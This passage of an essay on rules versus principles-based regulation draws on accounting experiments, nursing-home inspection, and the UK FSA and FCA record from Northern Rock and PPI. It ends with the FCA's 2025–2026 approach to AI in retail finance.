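Judges and disciplinary panels are subject to *hindsight bias*, the tendency of people who know that something happened to overestimate how likely it would have seemed beforehand. This matters less under a rule, because the panel only has to determine whether the lawyer checked the citation. Under a standard, it has to decide whether relying on the tool was reasonable when it already knows that the tool failed. Even trained and experienced decision-makers find the bias hard to resist. Korobkin suggested keeping the outcome from jurors where possible, or judging conduct against the customs of a trade. Hiding the outcome is hardly feasible when the complaint is about an invented case, and relying on custom doesn't help much while professional customs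 on AI are still forming.

Rules also affect what people consider decent behaviour. In Korobkin's example, a town bans noise above 100 decibels at night. Some people turn their music down because they learn from the limit what neighbours expect. A selfish person plays it at 99 decibels next to a sleeper's window. More worryingly, a considerate person may do so too, because they infer from the rule that 99 is acceptable. By the same reasoning, a conscientious lawyer who has checked every citation as a rule requires might feel less need to check whether the brief describes the facts correctly.

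Experiments suggest that people's response to vague and precise requirements depends a good deal on their beliefs about others. *Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms* (Feldman and Harel, 2008) found that rules and standards had similar effects on compliance unless participants had information about social norms. Vague wording may therefore do little harm by itself, but a lawyer's conduct under it could depend heavily on what colleagues seem to be doing.

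*Laws and Norms* reports another experiment, in which participants chose between actions that benefited them but could impose losses on strangers. Some had no law to follow. Others faced either strict liability, which makes people pay for any harm they cause, or a negligence rule, which makes them pay only if the action caused a net loss to society. Liability strengthened considerate behaviour, and strict liability apparently did so more than negligence. This may be because "pay for any harm you cause" is a clearer message. But the two rules also differ in when people have to pay, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of clarity.

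Korobkin concluded that neither form is better in general, which seems right given how many of these effects oppose each other.

### Accountants near a bright line

Accounting offers more direct evidence, because some of its standards contain exact thresholds and others ask for judgment. Leases are the usual example. For many years, a company that leased an aircraft had to record the lease as a debt if it was enough like a purchase, and could otherwise keep it off the balance sheet. If a rule treats a lease as a purchase once it covers 75% of the aircraft's useful life, a company that wants to look less indebted can sign a lease for 74%.

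In *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) surveyed 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms. The auditors described 515 cases in which they believed a client had tried to manipulate its reported earnings. Where a standard was precise, managers were more likely to arrange transactions around it, and auditors were less likely to make them correct the figures. Where it was imprecise, managers tended to attempt manipulation without arranging special transactions. The auditors required adjustments in 44% of all cases. The survey depends on auditors' memories and on the attempts they noticed, so we can't infer from it how much manipulation there would have been under different standards.

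*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports an experiment in which financial executives classified a hypothetical lease under a more or a less precise standard. Under the less precise standard, the executives agreed with each other more and were less likely to choose the aggressive treatment. A strong audit committee (the directors who oversee a company's accounts) made them less likely to choose that treatment only under the more precise standard.

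Brattle's *How Principles-Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation* (2017) describes the sample as nearly 100 American executives and links their restraint to a fear of being second-guessed. An exact threshold protects against such second-guessing. In University of Iowa's *Study finds rules-based accounting standards shield firms from litigation*, the researcher Mergenthaler explains that complicated rules give firms an "innocent misstatement" defence, because a plaintiff will struggle to prove that a mistake was deliberate.

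Hunter, Rose and colleagues, in *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, describe two experiments in which people were sometimes more self-serving under a precise rule than under a broad principle. In the first, by Psaros and Trotman, when it suited participants to keep another company out of their accounts, slightly more did so under a precise standard than under a broad one. In the second, Peytcheva paid people to classify a picture as a rabbit when it could equally be a duck. The type of guideline made no difference when the picture was clear enough, but when it was hard to make out, fewer people answered "rabbit" under a broad principle than under a rule.

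Hunter and colleagues then found that incentives can reverse this result. They gave a lease case to 135 people who prepare company accounts, more than half of them chief financial officers, and varied both the precision of the standard and the incentives. When the incentives rewarded short-term results, the precise standard led to more inflated earnings, as before. When they rewarded long-term performance, the precise standard led to lower reported earnings than the broad one. Lower earnings are not necessarily more honest, because a manager may want to save some profit for a later year. Still, the earlier experiments do not establish that broad principles make people behave well whatever they stand to gain.

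### Creative compliance

The sociologist of law Doreen McBarnet used the term **creative compliance** for conduct that meets the words of a rule but defeats its purpose. Unlike someone who breaks a rule and hopes nobody notices, a person who does this can show the regulator everything and still claim to be in the right. The 74% lease is a typical case. After an American standard required companies to put certain leases on their balance sheets, companies that had relied heavily on such leases switched to leases that could stay off the balance sheet, according to earlier research cited by Hunter and colleagues.

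People also game precise requirements outside finance. *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) describes American nursing homes where inspectors counted how many residents took part in activities. Managers had sleeping residents wheeled into the room to raise the number, although this made the activities worse for everyone else. One manager spoke of having "paper compliance without real compliance".

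A broad standard is harder to satisfy in form alone than a specific rule, because a court or regulator can consider whether its purpose was met, but people find ways to exploit standards too. American law reduces or removes the liability of organisations that can show they have an "effective" internal compliance programme. Kimberly Krawiec, a legal scholar, argued that there was little evidence that such programmes prevent misconduct and growing evidence that many are window-dressing. An organisation can show a court a training course and a policy manual much more easily than it can prove that misconduct fell, so a vague test that seems to be about results can become an unwritten checklist.

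### Thirty-one standards or a thousand regulations

Evidence from nursing-home inspection in several countries led Braithwaite and Braithwaite to give up their belief that precise rules are easier to apply consistently than broad standards. When they began the comparison, Australia's broad standards had rather embarrassed them.

From 1987, Australian inspectors judged nursing homes against 31 standards, such as whether staff respected residents' dignity and whether the home had a "homelike environment". The United States had more than 500 federal standards by 1986. Most American inspectors also had to enforce state rules, which brought the total to over a thousand.

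In the Australian test, an experienced nurse visited each of 50 sampled homes at the same time as the official team. The nurse and the team graded every standard as met, needing action, or needing urgent action, without telling each other what they thought. Their total scores for the homes had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 is the maximum. On the standard for a homelike environment, which sounds very subjective, they gave the same grade in 88% of homes, and in 94% after they discussed their findings.

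American inspectors were much less consistent. In Tennessee, two teams visited 21 homes a day apart, and the second cited 25% of the regulations that the first had cited. In Wisconsin, state and federal inspectors visited 20 homes about a month apart and found 437 violations, but agreed on 8% of them. In a later study, both teams visited 13 homes together, and 58% of violations appeared on both lists.

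These figures do not measure quite the same thing. The Australian percentages include cases where both sides agreed that a home had passed, while the American ones cover only violations. Raters can also more easily pick different regulations from a list of hundreds. Braithwaite and Braithwaite replied that fewer than half the homes passed 12 of the 31 Australian standards, and that the raters agreed about failures as often as about passes. They regarded the risk of citing the wrong regulation as a real defect of a long list, because a statistical explanation for the inconsistency does not reassure a manager. They also admitted that the samples were small and that their hypothesis might be wrong.

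Some evidence from within the United States supports this. When pairs of professionals in Wisconsin rated homes on just 11 criteria, the reliability of their ratings was 0.78. That suggests the length of the list matters, and that Australian inspectors were not simply better.

The researchers also watched 59 inspections in Australia and 44 in the United States. No American inspector could keep a thousand regulations in mind. Inspectors formed an impression of what was wrong and then searched for a regulation to cite, so the number of violations they cited depended partly on how hard they searched. One inspector said that colleagues used about 10% of the state regulations over and over. The long list therefore increased inspectors' discretion, although legislators had lengthened it to reduce that discretion. The Australian teams could discuss all 31 standards one by one, list the good and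 bad points under each, and explain their grades to the managers.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite thought that asking the residents helped as well, because inspectors who may never agree on what makes a nice meal can still agree on whether the residents like the food. They thought the lack of fixed procedures also helped, because inspectors could follow up anything suspicious. Until 1990, American inspectors had to pick residents at random, and some cheated to include a person who seemed neglected.

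Inspectors can be consistent without being accurate, and the Australian inspectors may have agreed partly because none of them looked very deeply. American inspectors watched how staff gave out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more, which the Australian visits missed. Braithwaite and Braithwaite wanted Australia to adopt some of these checks. They also suspected that inspectors in different Australian states would agree less than those within one state.

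Favorable conditions contributed a lot to how well the broad standards worked. Governments, the industry, unions and consumer groups had negotiated them together, and 93% of the country's directors of nursing had taken a course on them. When 410 directors graded their own homes, they agreed with the inspectors 92% of the time on average, even though they had strong reasons to grade generously. This suggests that shared understanding can limit self-serving interpretations.

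### Professionals who use AI

A professional body could create some of these conditions for AI. It might agree with practitioners, clients and software specialists on a few outcomes, such as keeping clients' information confidential and giving advice clients can rely on. Braithwaite and Braithwaite recommended training in which inspectors watch recordings of real encounters and argue about the right grade. Lawyers and disciplinary panels could grade and debate an AI-drafted contract or summary of medical records in the same way. This would also show how far they agreed on what "reasonable care" means, like Diver's test with hypothetical cases.

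Other conditions are harder to reproduce. The nursing-home inspectors visited regularly and talked to managers before anyone had to defend a lawsuit. Financial supervisors can do something similar, but a lawyer usually faces a disciplinary panel only after a complaint, when admitting doubt is risky.

The inspectors could also see the results for themselves or ask residents, who knew whether the food was cold. But a client often can't tell whether a contract drafted with AI has left out an important clause, and may not find out for years. Asking clients if they are satisfied would therefore miss some of the worst errors, so a regulator would need specialists to examine a sample of the work.

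The accounting evidence has a similar limit. Company executives were cautious under a broad standard because they expected somebody competent to question their choice. An opposing lawyer has a strong motive to look up every case in a court brief, but hardly anyone outside the firm reviews a private memo to a client. The same duty of care could therefore make a lawyer very cautious about the brief and careless about the memo, as in the first and last rows of the table.

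The participants in the accounting experiments also knew what they were choosing. Fear of being second-guessed can't restrain lawyers who believe an invented case is real, which is one more reason to give them a plain instruction to check.

Creative compliance is more likely at a firm that understands the rules and uses AI to cut costs. If a rule required a qualified person to review every document an AI system drafts, the firm could give one employee 300 drafts to approve in an eight-hour day, which leaves 96 seconds for each. Its records would show a human approval for every document. A regulator could discover how little the approvals meant only by reading some of the drafts and asking the employee what had needed changing.

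## What happened when financial regulators relied on principles?

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated British finance until 2013, applied broad standards to banks and insurers. Faults in these firms are harder to see than faults in a nursing home, because an insurance policy that will never pay out looks much like one that will. Both supporters and critics of principles still cite what happened to the FSA.

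### Eleven principles

The FSA's principles required firms to act with integrity and care, treat customers fairly, and communicate in a way that was "clear, fair and not misleading". The FSA could fine or publicly censure a firm for breaching a principle if it showed that the firm was at fault. Customers could not sue over the breach itself.

The FSA told Parliament in 1999 that regulators had introduced principles about ten years earlier because firms complained about the cost of a long and detailed rulebook. Black instead links the principles to a power struggle in 1992 between the FSA's predecessor, the Securities and Investments Board, and the industry's self-regulatory bodies. The Board could not order these bodies to amend their rulebooks, and its only sanction was to withdraw recognition from them. The ten principles gave the Board the authority it lacked because they bound every firm.

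In April 2007 the FSA launched a paper at an industry conference announcing that it would rely more on principles, according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Sets Out Future Of Regulation* (2007). Black lists the FSA's four reasons: detailed rules had failed to stop misconduct such as the mis-selling of financial products, principles would stay useful for longer in a changing market, senior managers and small firms would find them easier to understand, and firms would think about the purpose of a requirement instead of its letter. Black also attributes much of the political enthusiasm to London's competition with New York for business. Firms liked the idea but were not sure what it involved. The Financial Services Practitioner Panel's *The Practitioner Panel welcomes FSA paper on Principles-based regulation* mentions that they had been asking the FSA to explain what it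 meant by "principles-based regulation" and what it would expect of them.

The FSA had already used its principles successfully in a case against Citigroup. Five of the bank's traders in London had used a computer program to sell €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, and then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. They disrupted several markets for days but broke no specific rule, because nobody had imagined the strategy. In 2005 the FSA fined Citigroup £4 million for breaching two principles, on care and on risk management, and made it give up £9.96 million in profit. A regulator with only detailed rules could not have done this. But the case was fairly easy, because the program had sent orders for more of one bond than existed, and most traders would have known without a rule that this was reckless.

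The National Audit Office (2007) warned that the FSA's new principles-based approach gave supervisors more responsibility for decisions, which made the quality of staff crucial. The FSA planned to spend an extra £50 million over three years on improving the organisation, including training.

### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a mortgage bank that depended heavily on short-term loans from other financial institutions. When the market for these loans froze in the summer of 2007, the bank could not replace the ones coming due. Depositors queued to withdraw their savings in September, and the government nationalised the bank the following February. A parliamentary committee called the episode a "substantial failure of regulation".

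The FSA's internal auditors reached a similar conclusion in March 2008. *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis* (Ford, 2010) reports that they found too few supervisors, and that those responsible for Northern Rock changed extraordinarily often and had very little direct contact with its executives. The supervisors also had no reliable process for getting a complete picture of the bank's problems. The division that supervised large retail banks had lost about twenty staff since 2004 while taking on complex new work, including the FSA's programme on treating customers fairly. The *Financial Times* later reported that the FSA had identified during a 2004 exercise the danger Northern Rock posed to the wider system.

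None of these findings concerns the wording of a requirement. The bank had also met its numerical capital requirements before the run, so it did not fail because of a general lack of precise rules. A strict limit on short-term borrowing might have helped even with so few supervisors, but someone would first have had to recognize the danger of that borrowing.

Hector Sants, who became the FSA's chief executive in 2007, at first kept its principles-based approach. Hamilton (2007) reported that in October of that year Sants said the market turmoil reaffirmed the value of principles, though detailed rules would remain where they worked better, such as for how firms present key information to consumers. *Sants stands by FSA principles-based approach* describes a later speech in which he kept to the same agenda despite Northern Rock.

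By March 2009, however, Sants was saying that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles", as quoted in Professional Adviser's *FSA admits weakness of 'principles-based' regulation*. In the same speech he said that "People should be very frightened of the FSA". Katten's *FSA Chief Executive Signals Regulatory Sea Change Intensive Supervision* (2009) reports that the FSA planned to add 280 specialists and supervisors by the end of the year, a 30% increase in supervisory capacity.

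Sants denied having abandoned principles, according to *People should be frightened of FSA, says Sants*, although Compliance Week took the speech as the end of the FSA's philosophy of principles. The eleven principles stayed in the rulebook. Sants said the change was in what supervisors did. They had not previously thought it their job to question a bank's overall business strategy, but now they would "make judgments on the judgments of senior management". Principles make this job necessary. Black observed in 2010 that the FSA had invested so much of its reputation in the old label that it had to withdraw the label. The FSA relaunched the approach as "outcome based regulation".

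The remark about people without principles is a weak diagnosis, but it contains a serious idea. Robert Baldwin, a scholar of regulation whose work Black discusses, argued that supervisors can negotiate over a principle with firms that are well informed and well intentioned, but that with firms that are neither, they are more effective when they point to a precise rule and tell the firm to follow it.

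### Did principles cause the crisis?

Ford blames regulators who trusted the industry too much, not the principles themselves. In Ford's view, people confused principles with self-regulation because politicians praised principles for reducing the burden on business. The Turner Review, which FSA chairman Adair Turner published in March 2009, supports this reading. By Ford's account, it barely mentions principles-based regulation. It blames the beliefs that markets generally correct themselves, that market discipline contains risk, that senior managers are better placed than regulators to manage risk, and that open markets protect consumers better than product controls do.

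Ford also points to the United States, which fared no better although its securities regulation is traditionally rule-heavy. Many of the worst products there were sold privately, outside the rules for public markets, and credit-rating agencies and much of the "shadow banking" system had little oversight. Under one programme, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let five large investment banks set their capital reserves using their own risk models. The division responsible had seven staff and no director for this work, and it completed no inspections of the banks over eighteen months.

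That example supports Ford's argument but also raises a problem for it. Ford argues that principles do better than rules in fast-moving markets, and a central reason is that they let firms work out the details. So American regulation failed partly where it most resembled the British kind. The comparison shows that a thick rulebook is no protection when the important risks fall outside it, or when the regulator lets firms write the important part themselves, but not that a firm numerical limit on borrowing would also have failed. Ford accepts that the crisis challenges delegation, though not fundamentally, and suggests that some requirements, such as capital, may be better as bright-line rules.

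Light supervision explains more of what went wrong than the choice of principles over rules does, but the two are related. A supervisor can check a ratio in an afternoon, while judging whether a bank's resources are "adequate" takes expertise, time and a willingness to argue with its managers. Losing supervisors therefore does more harm to a regulator that relies on principles than to one that relies on specific rules.

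### The opposite lesson from Enron

A few years earlier, in 2001, the American energy company Enron had collapsed after concealing debts in separate entities that it left out of its accounts. American practice at the time allowed a company to leave out such an entity if, among other conditions, outside investors had contributed at least 3% of the entity's assets. Critics blamed rules with thresholds like this for the scandal, and Congress told the SEC to study whether accounting should rely on principles.

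In a 2003 report, the SEC's staff argued that standards full of thresholds and exceptions showed companies how to avoid them, but that principles alone gave accountants too little guidance and made enforcement difficult. They recommended "objectives-oriented" standards instead, which state their purpose, include enough detail for consistent use, and keep exceptions and thresholds to a minimum. The later experiments with leases give this some support.

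This argument explained Enron less well. At least one of the company's most important entities failed even the 3% test, so Enron had broken the rule as well as exploiting it. The legal scholar David Kershaw compared the relevant British and American accounting provisions and found them almost identical. British regulators still escaped much of the political fallout, Black reports, partly because they could call their system principles-based.

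### Flexible principles and unofficial rulebooks

In 2008, Black described seven paradoxes of principles-based regulation. Several concern how a general principle acquires a precise meaning that nobody has formally enacted.

The rules of AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies, did not specify what proportion of its shares a company must offer to the public. In practice the Exchange expected at least 10%. Regular advisers knew this, so the vague wording caused them no trouble, but a newcomer could not have found the figure in the rules. The FSA explained "treating customers fairly" through speeches, case studies and policy papers, and compliance officers searched each new speech for hints of a change. The principle was meant to be easy to understand, but it became harder to follow as the explanations multiplied.

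Firms also made their own behaviour more uniform. They could choose how to treat customers fairly, but many hired the same consultants, who sold them similar systems. Others acted cautiously because they could not predict what the FSA would accept. Black cites anecdotal evidence of an "arms race" in expensive compliance models. There was no detailed research yet on what firms had done, so this part of the account is plausible but unproven.

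Enforcement can be too lax or too strict. If the regulator never punishes a breach, nobody takes the principles seriously. If it punishes every mistake, firms demand detailed rules to protect themselves, and the system goes back to the detailed rules that principles were supposed to replace. Firms also object when a regulator condemns something it has tolerated for years. They did so over a review of pension sales in the 1990s, and the regulator needed political backing to go ahead.

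Principles give a firm's compliance staff more decisions to make, which strengthens a department that already has influence and overloads one that does not. In a survey by the accounting firm PwC, 30% of financial institutions said that their boards' incomplete acceptance or understanding of compliance was a significant obstacle to achieving it. Principles should encourage people to ask whether something is right, but Black also worried that a firm unsure of their meaning may treat compliance as one more risk to manage. The firm would then ask how likely it is to be caught and what the consequences would be.

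The last paradox is that principles depend on trust, which they can help to build but cannot create alone. Firms have to believe that the regulator will apply a principle predictably, and the regulator has to believe that firms are trying to meet the principle's purpose. Principles might also destroy trust, though Black does not say so, if a firm thinks it has done what the regulator asked and then receives a large bill. British banks made almost exactly that complaint in 2010.

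### Payment protection insurance

Payment protection insurance (PPI) was supposed to cover a borrower's repayments after illness or redundancy. Banks sold it with loans, often to people who did not know it was optional or could not have claimed on it. Customers complained to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free alternative to the courts. The Ombudsman upheld 89% of PPI complaints in the year to March 2009. In August 2010 the FSA told firms how to handle these complaints. It listed common failings in past sales and linked them to its principles and rules. If a sale had been substantially flawed, firms were to assume that the customer would not have bought the policy, unless there was evidence that they would.

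The British Bankers' Association asked the High Court to strike this down. It argued that customers could not sue for breach of a principle, so a breach should not entitle them to compensation by another route. It also argued that the FSA had written detailed rules for insurance sales to put the principles into effect, so a firm that followed the rules had done what the principles required.

In *British Bankers Association v The Financial Services Authority*, the judge, Ouseley (2011), rejected both arguments. Parliament had told the ombudsman to decide what was "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances", which is broader than what a customer could win in court. The principles were "the ever present substrata to which the specific rules are added", so following a rule did not excuse a firm that had breached the underlying principle.

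The rules required the seller to provide a written summary of the policy and to tell the customer that it was important to read it, but they did not cover the rest of the conversation. A salesperson could hand over an accurate summary and then talk only about the advantages, leaving the customer with a false impression. Ouseley saw no conflict in using the principles to require a balanced sales talk, because this did not oblige anyone to break a rule. An FSA official also pointed out that no specific rule on insurance sales prohibited selling a policy to someone the seller knew could never claim.

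The FSA also relied on a case from 2000 about a solicitor who had been slow to deal with correspondence. The solicitor argued that this could not be professional misconduct because no specific rule required speed. The court disagreed, reasoning that professional bodies write specific rules for the most common problems without permitting everything else. Ouseley thought the comparison with PPI was imperfect but somewhat helpful. The case applies more directly to lawyers who follow a rule on citations but mislead the judge in some other way.

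The banks reasonably complained about a lack of certainty. They had trained their staff to follow the detailed rules. In 2006 the ombudsman had rejected a complaint about a policy's poor refund terms because the documents disclosed them. According to the banks' lawyers, a later customer won even though the summary had disclosed the terms in a form that the industry had agreed with the FSA. The ombudsman denied changing its approach, and Ouseley thought it very likely that it had not. But he added that if the ombudsman found against a firm that had followed the relevant rules, it had to say so and give adequate reasons. His provisional view was that some of the decisions did not do this.

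Firms that complied with the detailed rules may rarely have lost on the principles alone. The ombudsman had made tens of thousands of PPI decisions in two years and said it knew of no such case. Much of the mis-selling also broke specific rules. The judgment established that the principles could support redress by themselves, but it did not show that they accounted for most of it.

Fountain Court Chambers' *FSA wins landmark judicial review on PPI mis-selling* (2011) gave the estimated cost of the FSA's measures as between £1.1 billion and £3.2 billion. When the banks accepted defeat, the FSA had counted more than 1.5 million complaints. Firms eventually paid about £38 billion, roughly twelve times the upper estimate. The two figures are not fully comparable, because a 2014 Supreme Court decision on hidden commission brought in further claims. Still, the size of the payout counts against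 the view that principles are soft regulation.

The principles gave customers a better chance of compensation, but it is less clear that they guided anyone's conduct. They had applied to PPI sales since January 2005, and they did not stop banks from selling the policies in the more than five years before the FSA's package.

### The Consumer Duty and car loans

The FSA's successor, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), tried to make its principles better at preventing harm. In 2021, Parliament required it to consult on whether financial firms should owe consumers a duty of care. This led to the Consumer Duty, which came into force in July 2023. Under a new twelfth principle, a firm must "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Three broad rules support it: act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. Firms have to monitor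 the results their customers get, so a bank should find out before an ombudsman does that an insurance policy rarely pays out.

The Duty resembles the earlier principles in some ways. Customers still cannot sue for a breach of it, and the FCA published more than a hundred pages of guidance on what it means. The next section covers how well the Duty works when AI makes the decisions.

Car loans have since tested how well general standards of fairness work for a mass product. Many lenders let car dealers set a customer's interest rate and paid them more commission for a higher rate. The FCA banned this with a specific rule in January 2021, but the ban did not help people who had already signed loan agreements. In October 2024 the Court of Appeal decided that dealers owed their customers a duty of loyalty and that lenders were liable for commission the customers had not properly agreed to. Some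 analysts estimated that the industry could have to pay tens of billions of pounds.

The Supreme Court largely reversed that decision in August 2025. It held that a dealer selling a car is pursuing its own interests and does not owe the buyer that kind of loyalty. One customer, Marcus Johnson, still won, because a consumer credit statute lets courts remedy an "unfair" relationship between lender and borrower. The commission was a quarter of the amount Johnson borrowed and 55% of the total charge for credit, and the documents concealed the dealer's tie to the lender.

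Judging this kind of unfairness means considering all the circumstances, which is manageable for one borrower but not for millions. The FCA's proposed redress scheme of October 2025 therefore replaced most of that inquiry with fixed tests. For instance, commission would count as unfairly high if it was at least 35% of the total cost of credit and at least 10% of the loan, and the lender had not properly disclosed it. The FCA estimated that 14.2 million agreements would qualify for compensation averaging about £700 each, and that lenders would pay £8.2 billion. Its final rules of March 2026 narrowed the scheme to about 12 million agreements and an estimated £7.5 billion.

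This applies Kaplow's argument about frequency to compensation. The drawback is that lenders treated some borrowers just below 35% as badly as others just above it. The lenders, however, learned where the line was only after making the loans. Most of the agreements also predate the Consumer Duty, so the scheme provides little evidence about whether the Duty prevents harm.

### Where principles worked

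The FSA's principles were most useful against conduct that was plainly wrong but that no rule-maker had foreseen, as at Citigroup, and for harm that money could repair, as with PPI. Money cannot repair all the harm from a bank run, because compensating depositors does not undo the damage to other banks, and an investigation afterwards comes too late. This is a good reason to have numerical limits on capital and borrowing even in a system that otherwise relies on principles.

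As everyday guidance, principles depended on people already understanding them in much the same way. AIM's advisers shared that understanding because they dealt constantly with one another and the Exchange. Firms also needed enough expertise to use their freedom. In a study commissioned by British Columbia's securities regulator, four brokerage firms said that the daily and monthly reviews their rules required were bad at revealing patterns of abuse. All four had built their own systems to look for those patterns, and the study concluded that a broad duty to supervise effectively would protect investors better and cost less. The finding needs some caution because the regulator already favoured principles and the firms wanted fewer rules, but it is credible that firms with their own working systems gained little from the required reviews.

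The regulator needed even more. Ford lists enough staff, reliable information about firms, the expertise to test that information independently, and scepticism about what the industry says. The FSA lacked several of these when it supervised Northern Rock and began to pay for them only afterwards.

Regulators of other professions were adopting principles-based regulation just as the FSA dropped the term. Black noted in 2010 that the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales, had said it would be principles-based, and that the Solicitors Regulation Authority was adopting a similar approach under the name "outcomes-focused". Copying the wording of a principle costs a legal regulator almost nothing, but it is much more expensive to employ people who can visit thousands of small firms, understand the software those firms use, and question what they are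 told about it.

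## Do financial firms' general duties still work when AI makes decisions?

The FCA has written no rules specifically for AI. It relies mainly on two sets of general duties, the Consumer Duty and the **Senior Managers Regime**. The latter makes named executives personally answerable for parts of a firm. Each executive has a written statement of responsibilities and must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in the areas it covers. Parliament created the regime after the 2008 crisis because regulators had struggled to hold individual bankers responsible.

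Both apply whatever tools a firm uses, so the executive in charge of lending may have to answer for a language model's unfair decisions.

### Why the FCA has no AI rulebook

In December 2025 the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, confirmed that it planned no AI-specific rules. According to a compliance guide by Braidwood, Rathi's reason was that the technology changes every three to six months. The FCA told a parliamentary inquiry much the same. BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025) describes the approach the FCA defended there as technology-neutral, based on principles and focused on outcomes.

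Rathi was right about the speed. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) cites measurements of the longest software tasks that AI models can complete on their own about half the time, where a task's length is the time it takes a person. That length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. The FCA normally has to consult the public before it makes a rule, so a rule about what models can safely do might be out of date before it took effect.

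The argument that AI changes too fast for specific rules is weaker against rules about what firms do. For example, a rule requiring lenders to record which model version made each decision would remain just as useful after ten new models. Rapid change also makes general duties harder to follow, because firms have few past decisions about current tools to learn from.

### The Treasury Committee's criticism

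On 20 January 2026, the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises the financial regulators, reported that more than three-quarters of UK financial firms were using AI, including to assess credit and process insurance claims. The committee worried that customers could not find out why an AI system had refused them, that finely tailored products might exclude disadvantaged people, and that the industry depended on a few American technology companies. It concluded that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were taking a "wait and see" approach that exposed the public to potentially serious harm.

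Most of this evidence concerned risks rather than harm that had already happened, but the criticism may still be right. Banks mis-sold payment protection insurance for years under sound principles before the regulator intervened, and an AI system can repeat a mistake much faster than a sales force can.

The committee wanted the Bank and the FCA to run stress tests based on AI failures. According to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), it also wanted the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026. The guidance was to cover how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers need about the systems they are responsible for.

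The regulators replied in April 2026. The FCA kept its position on rules but agreed to give firms more help. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, examples of good and bad practice are due by the end of the year. Also in April, the FCA published what it had learned from about 140 firms during 2025. MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026) reports that firms found it a "challenge" to judge whether their suppliers' use of AI fitted their own limits on risk. The FCA knew about this difficulty with the existing duties but added no new expectations in response, leaving firms to deal with it for the time being.

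### From operator to observer

The FCA's board had meanwhile asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to review how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. Mills received 140 written submissions and published the review in July 2026. The review sorts uses of AI by what the human still does. An *operator* uses AI as a tool, while an *observer* only monitors a system that acts within preset limits. The table gives Mills's five roles, with an example of each and an assessment of how well existing regulation works for it. "Operational resilience" refers to the rules that require firms to keep important services running when something fails.

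| Human's role | What the AI might do | Senior Managers Regime and Consumer Duty | Operational resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Summarise a product's terms | Work well | Already harder, because many firms depend on a few providers |
| Collaborator | Compare savings accounts together with the user | Work well | Harder as more firms use similar systems |
| Consultant | Build a plan for switching accounts and ask for preferences | Work, if people challenge the AI's output | Shared models may make firms fail together |
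| Approver | Prepare a transfer for a person to authorise | Harder to apply | Under pressure |
| Observer | Carry out transfers and log them for review | Under pressure | Possible failure across the whole system |

Mills concluded that the overall framework "remains sound". The firms and other bodies that responded wanted to know how to apply it but did not want to change it, and none argued for a different model of accountability. A response from the industry group TheCityUK, *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, shows that some of its members would have liked non-binding worked scenarios, while others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a problem.

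This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Mills had helped to build the Consumer Duty and firms have an obvious interest in getting more certainty without more obligations. In 2007, firms similarly welcomed principles-based regulation and then asked the FSA what it meant. But Mills was still fairly critical of the system in the findings about greater autonomy.

Mills writes that in the observer role, accountability "remains clear but harder to exercise". Under the regime, a named executive must still answer for lending, but may be unable to show any real control over thousands of decisions by a system that keeps changing. Elsewhere Mills is less sure that accountability stays clear, and warns that the regulator may struggle to identify who was responsible in practice.

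The Consumer Duty has a similar problem. It requires firms to help customers make informed decisions, but an AI agent that manages someone's savings might make thousands of small decisions that the customer never sees. Agreeing once at the start may not be meaningful consent to all of them, and the customer could lose money before noticing. Personalised pricing is difficult too, because a firm that charges each customer a different price may be matching the price to the service, or it may just be charging more to people who are unlikely to leave.

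To deal with these problems, Mills's third recommendation is that the FCA should track how far firms have moved towards the observer role and clarify what the two regimes require of them. The FCA should expect firms to test systems in use as well as before launch, and to have controls that detect when a system goes outside its limits. It should also speed up its own rule-making, which would weaken the argument that rules can't keep up. Mills expects some frameworks to need changing once systems move beyond the approver stage, but leaves the FCA to judge when that has happened.

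Some firms are probably already close to that point. Mills reports that more than half of the firms in an industry survey were testing or using AI agents, though mostly for limited tasks and under human oversight.

### The examples of October 2026

The FCA published its promised *AI in financial services* (2026) on 19 October. It gives examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervision, contact with firms and testing programmes. According to LawFuel, it focuses on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The FCA also warned firms about relying too much on AI providers, O'Hanlon reports in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026).

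The FCA therefore met the committee's deadline, but lawyers disagree about how much the examples help. The law firm Latham & Watkins, whose analysis LawFuel published, advised firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought the publication did little to clarify those expectations, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026).

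Lawyers also expect penalties. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports their warning that the FCA would act on failings it had detected at more than 200 firms. Lawyers who advise on compliance benefit from such warnings, and the number of firms doesn't show whether the duties were too vague or the firms ignored duties they understood. But if many of the firms honestly misread what the FCA wanted, punishing them would repeat a pattern Black described, in which strict enforcement of principles makes firms demand detailed rules.

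In late November the FCA added a page on AI agents. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the FCA gave a reminder that regulatory obligations stay with the firm and its senior managers. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) is also addressed to technology providers and social media platforms. Many of these companies don't need FCA authorisation, so the Consumer Duty does not bind them.

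### A lending agent that changes every month

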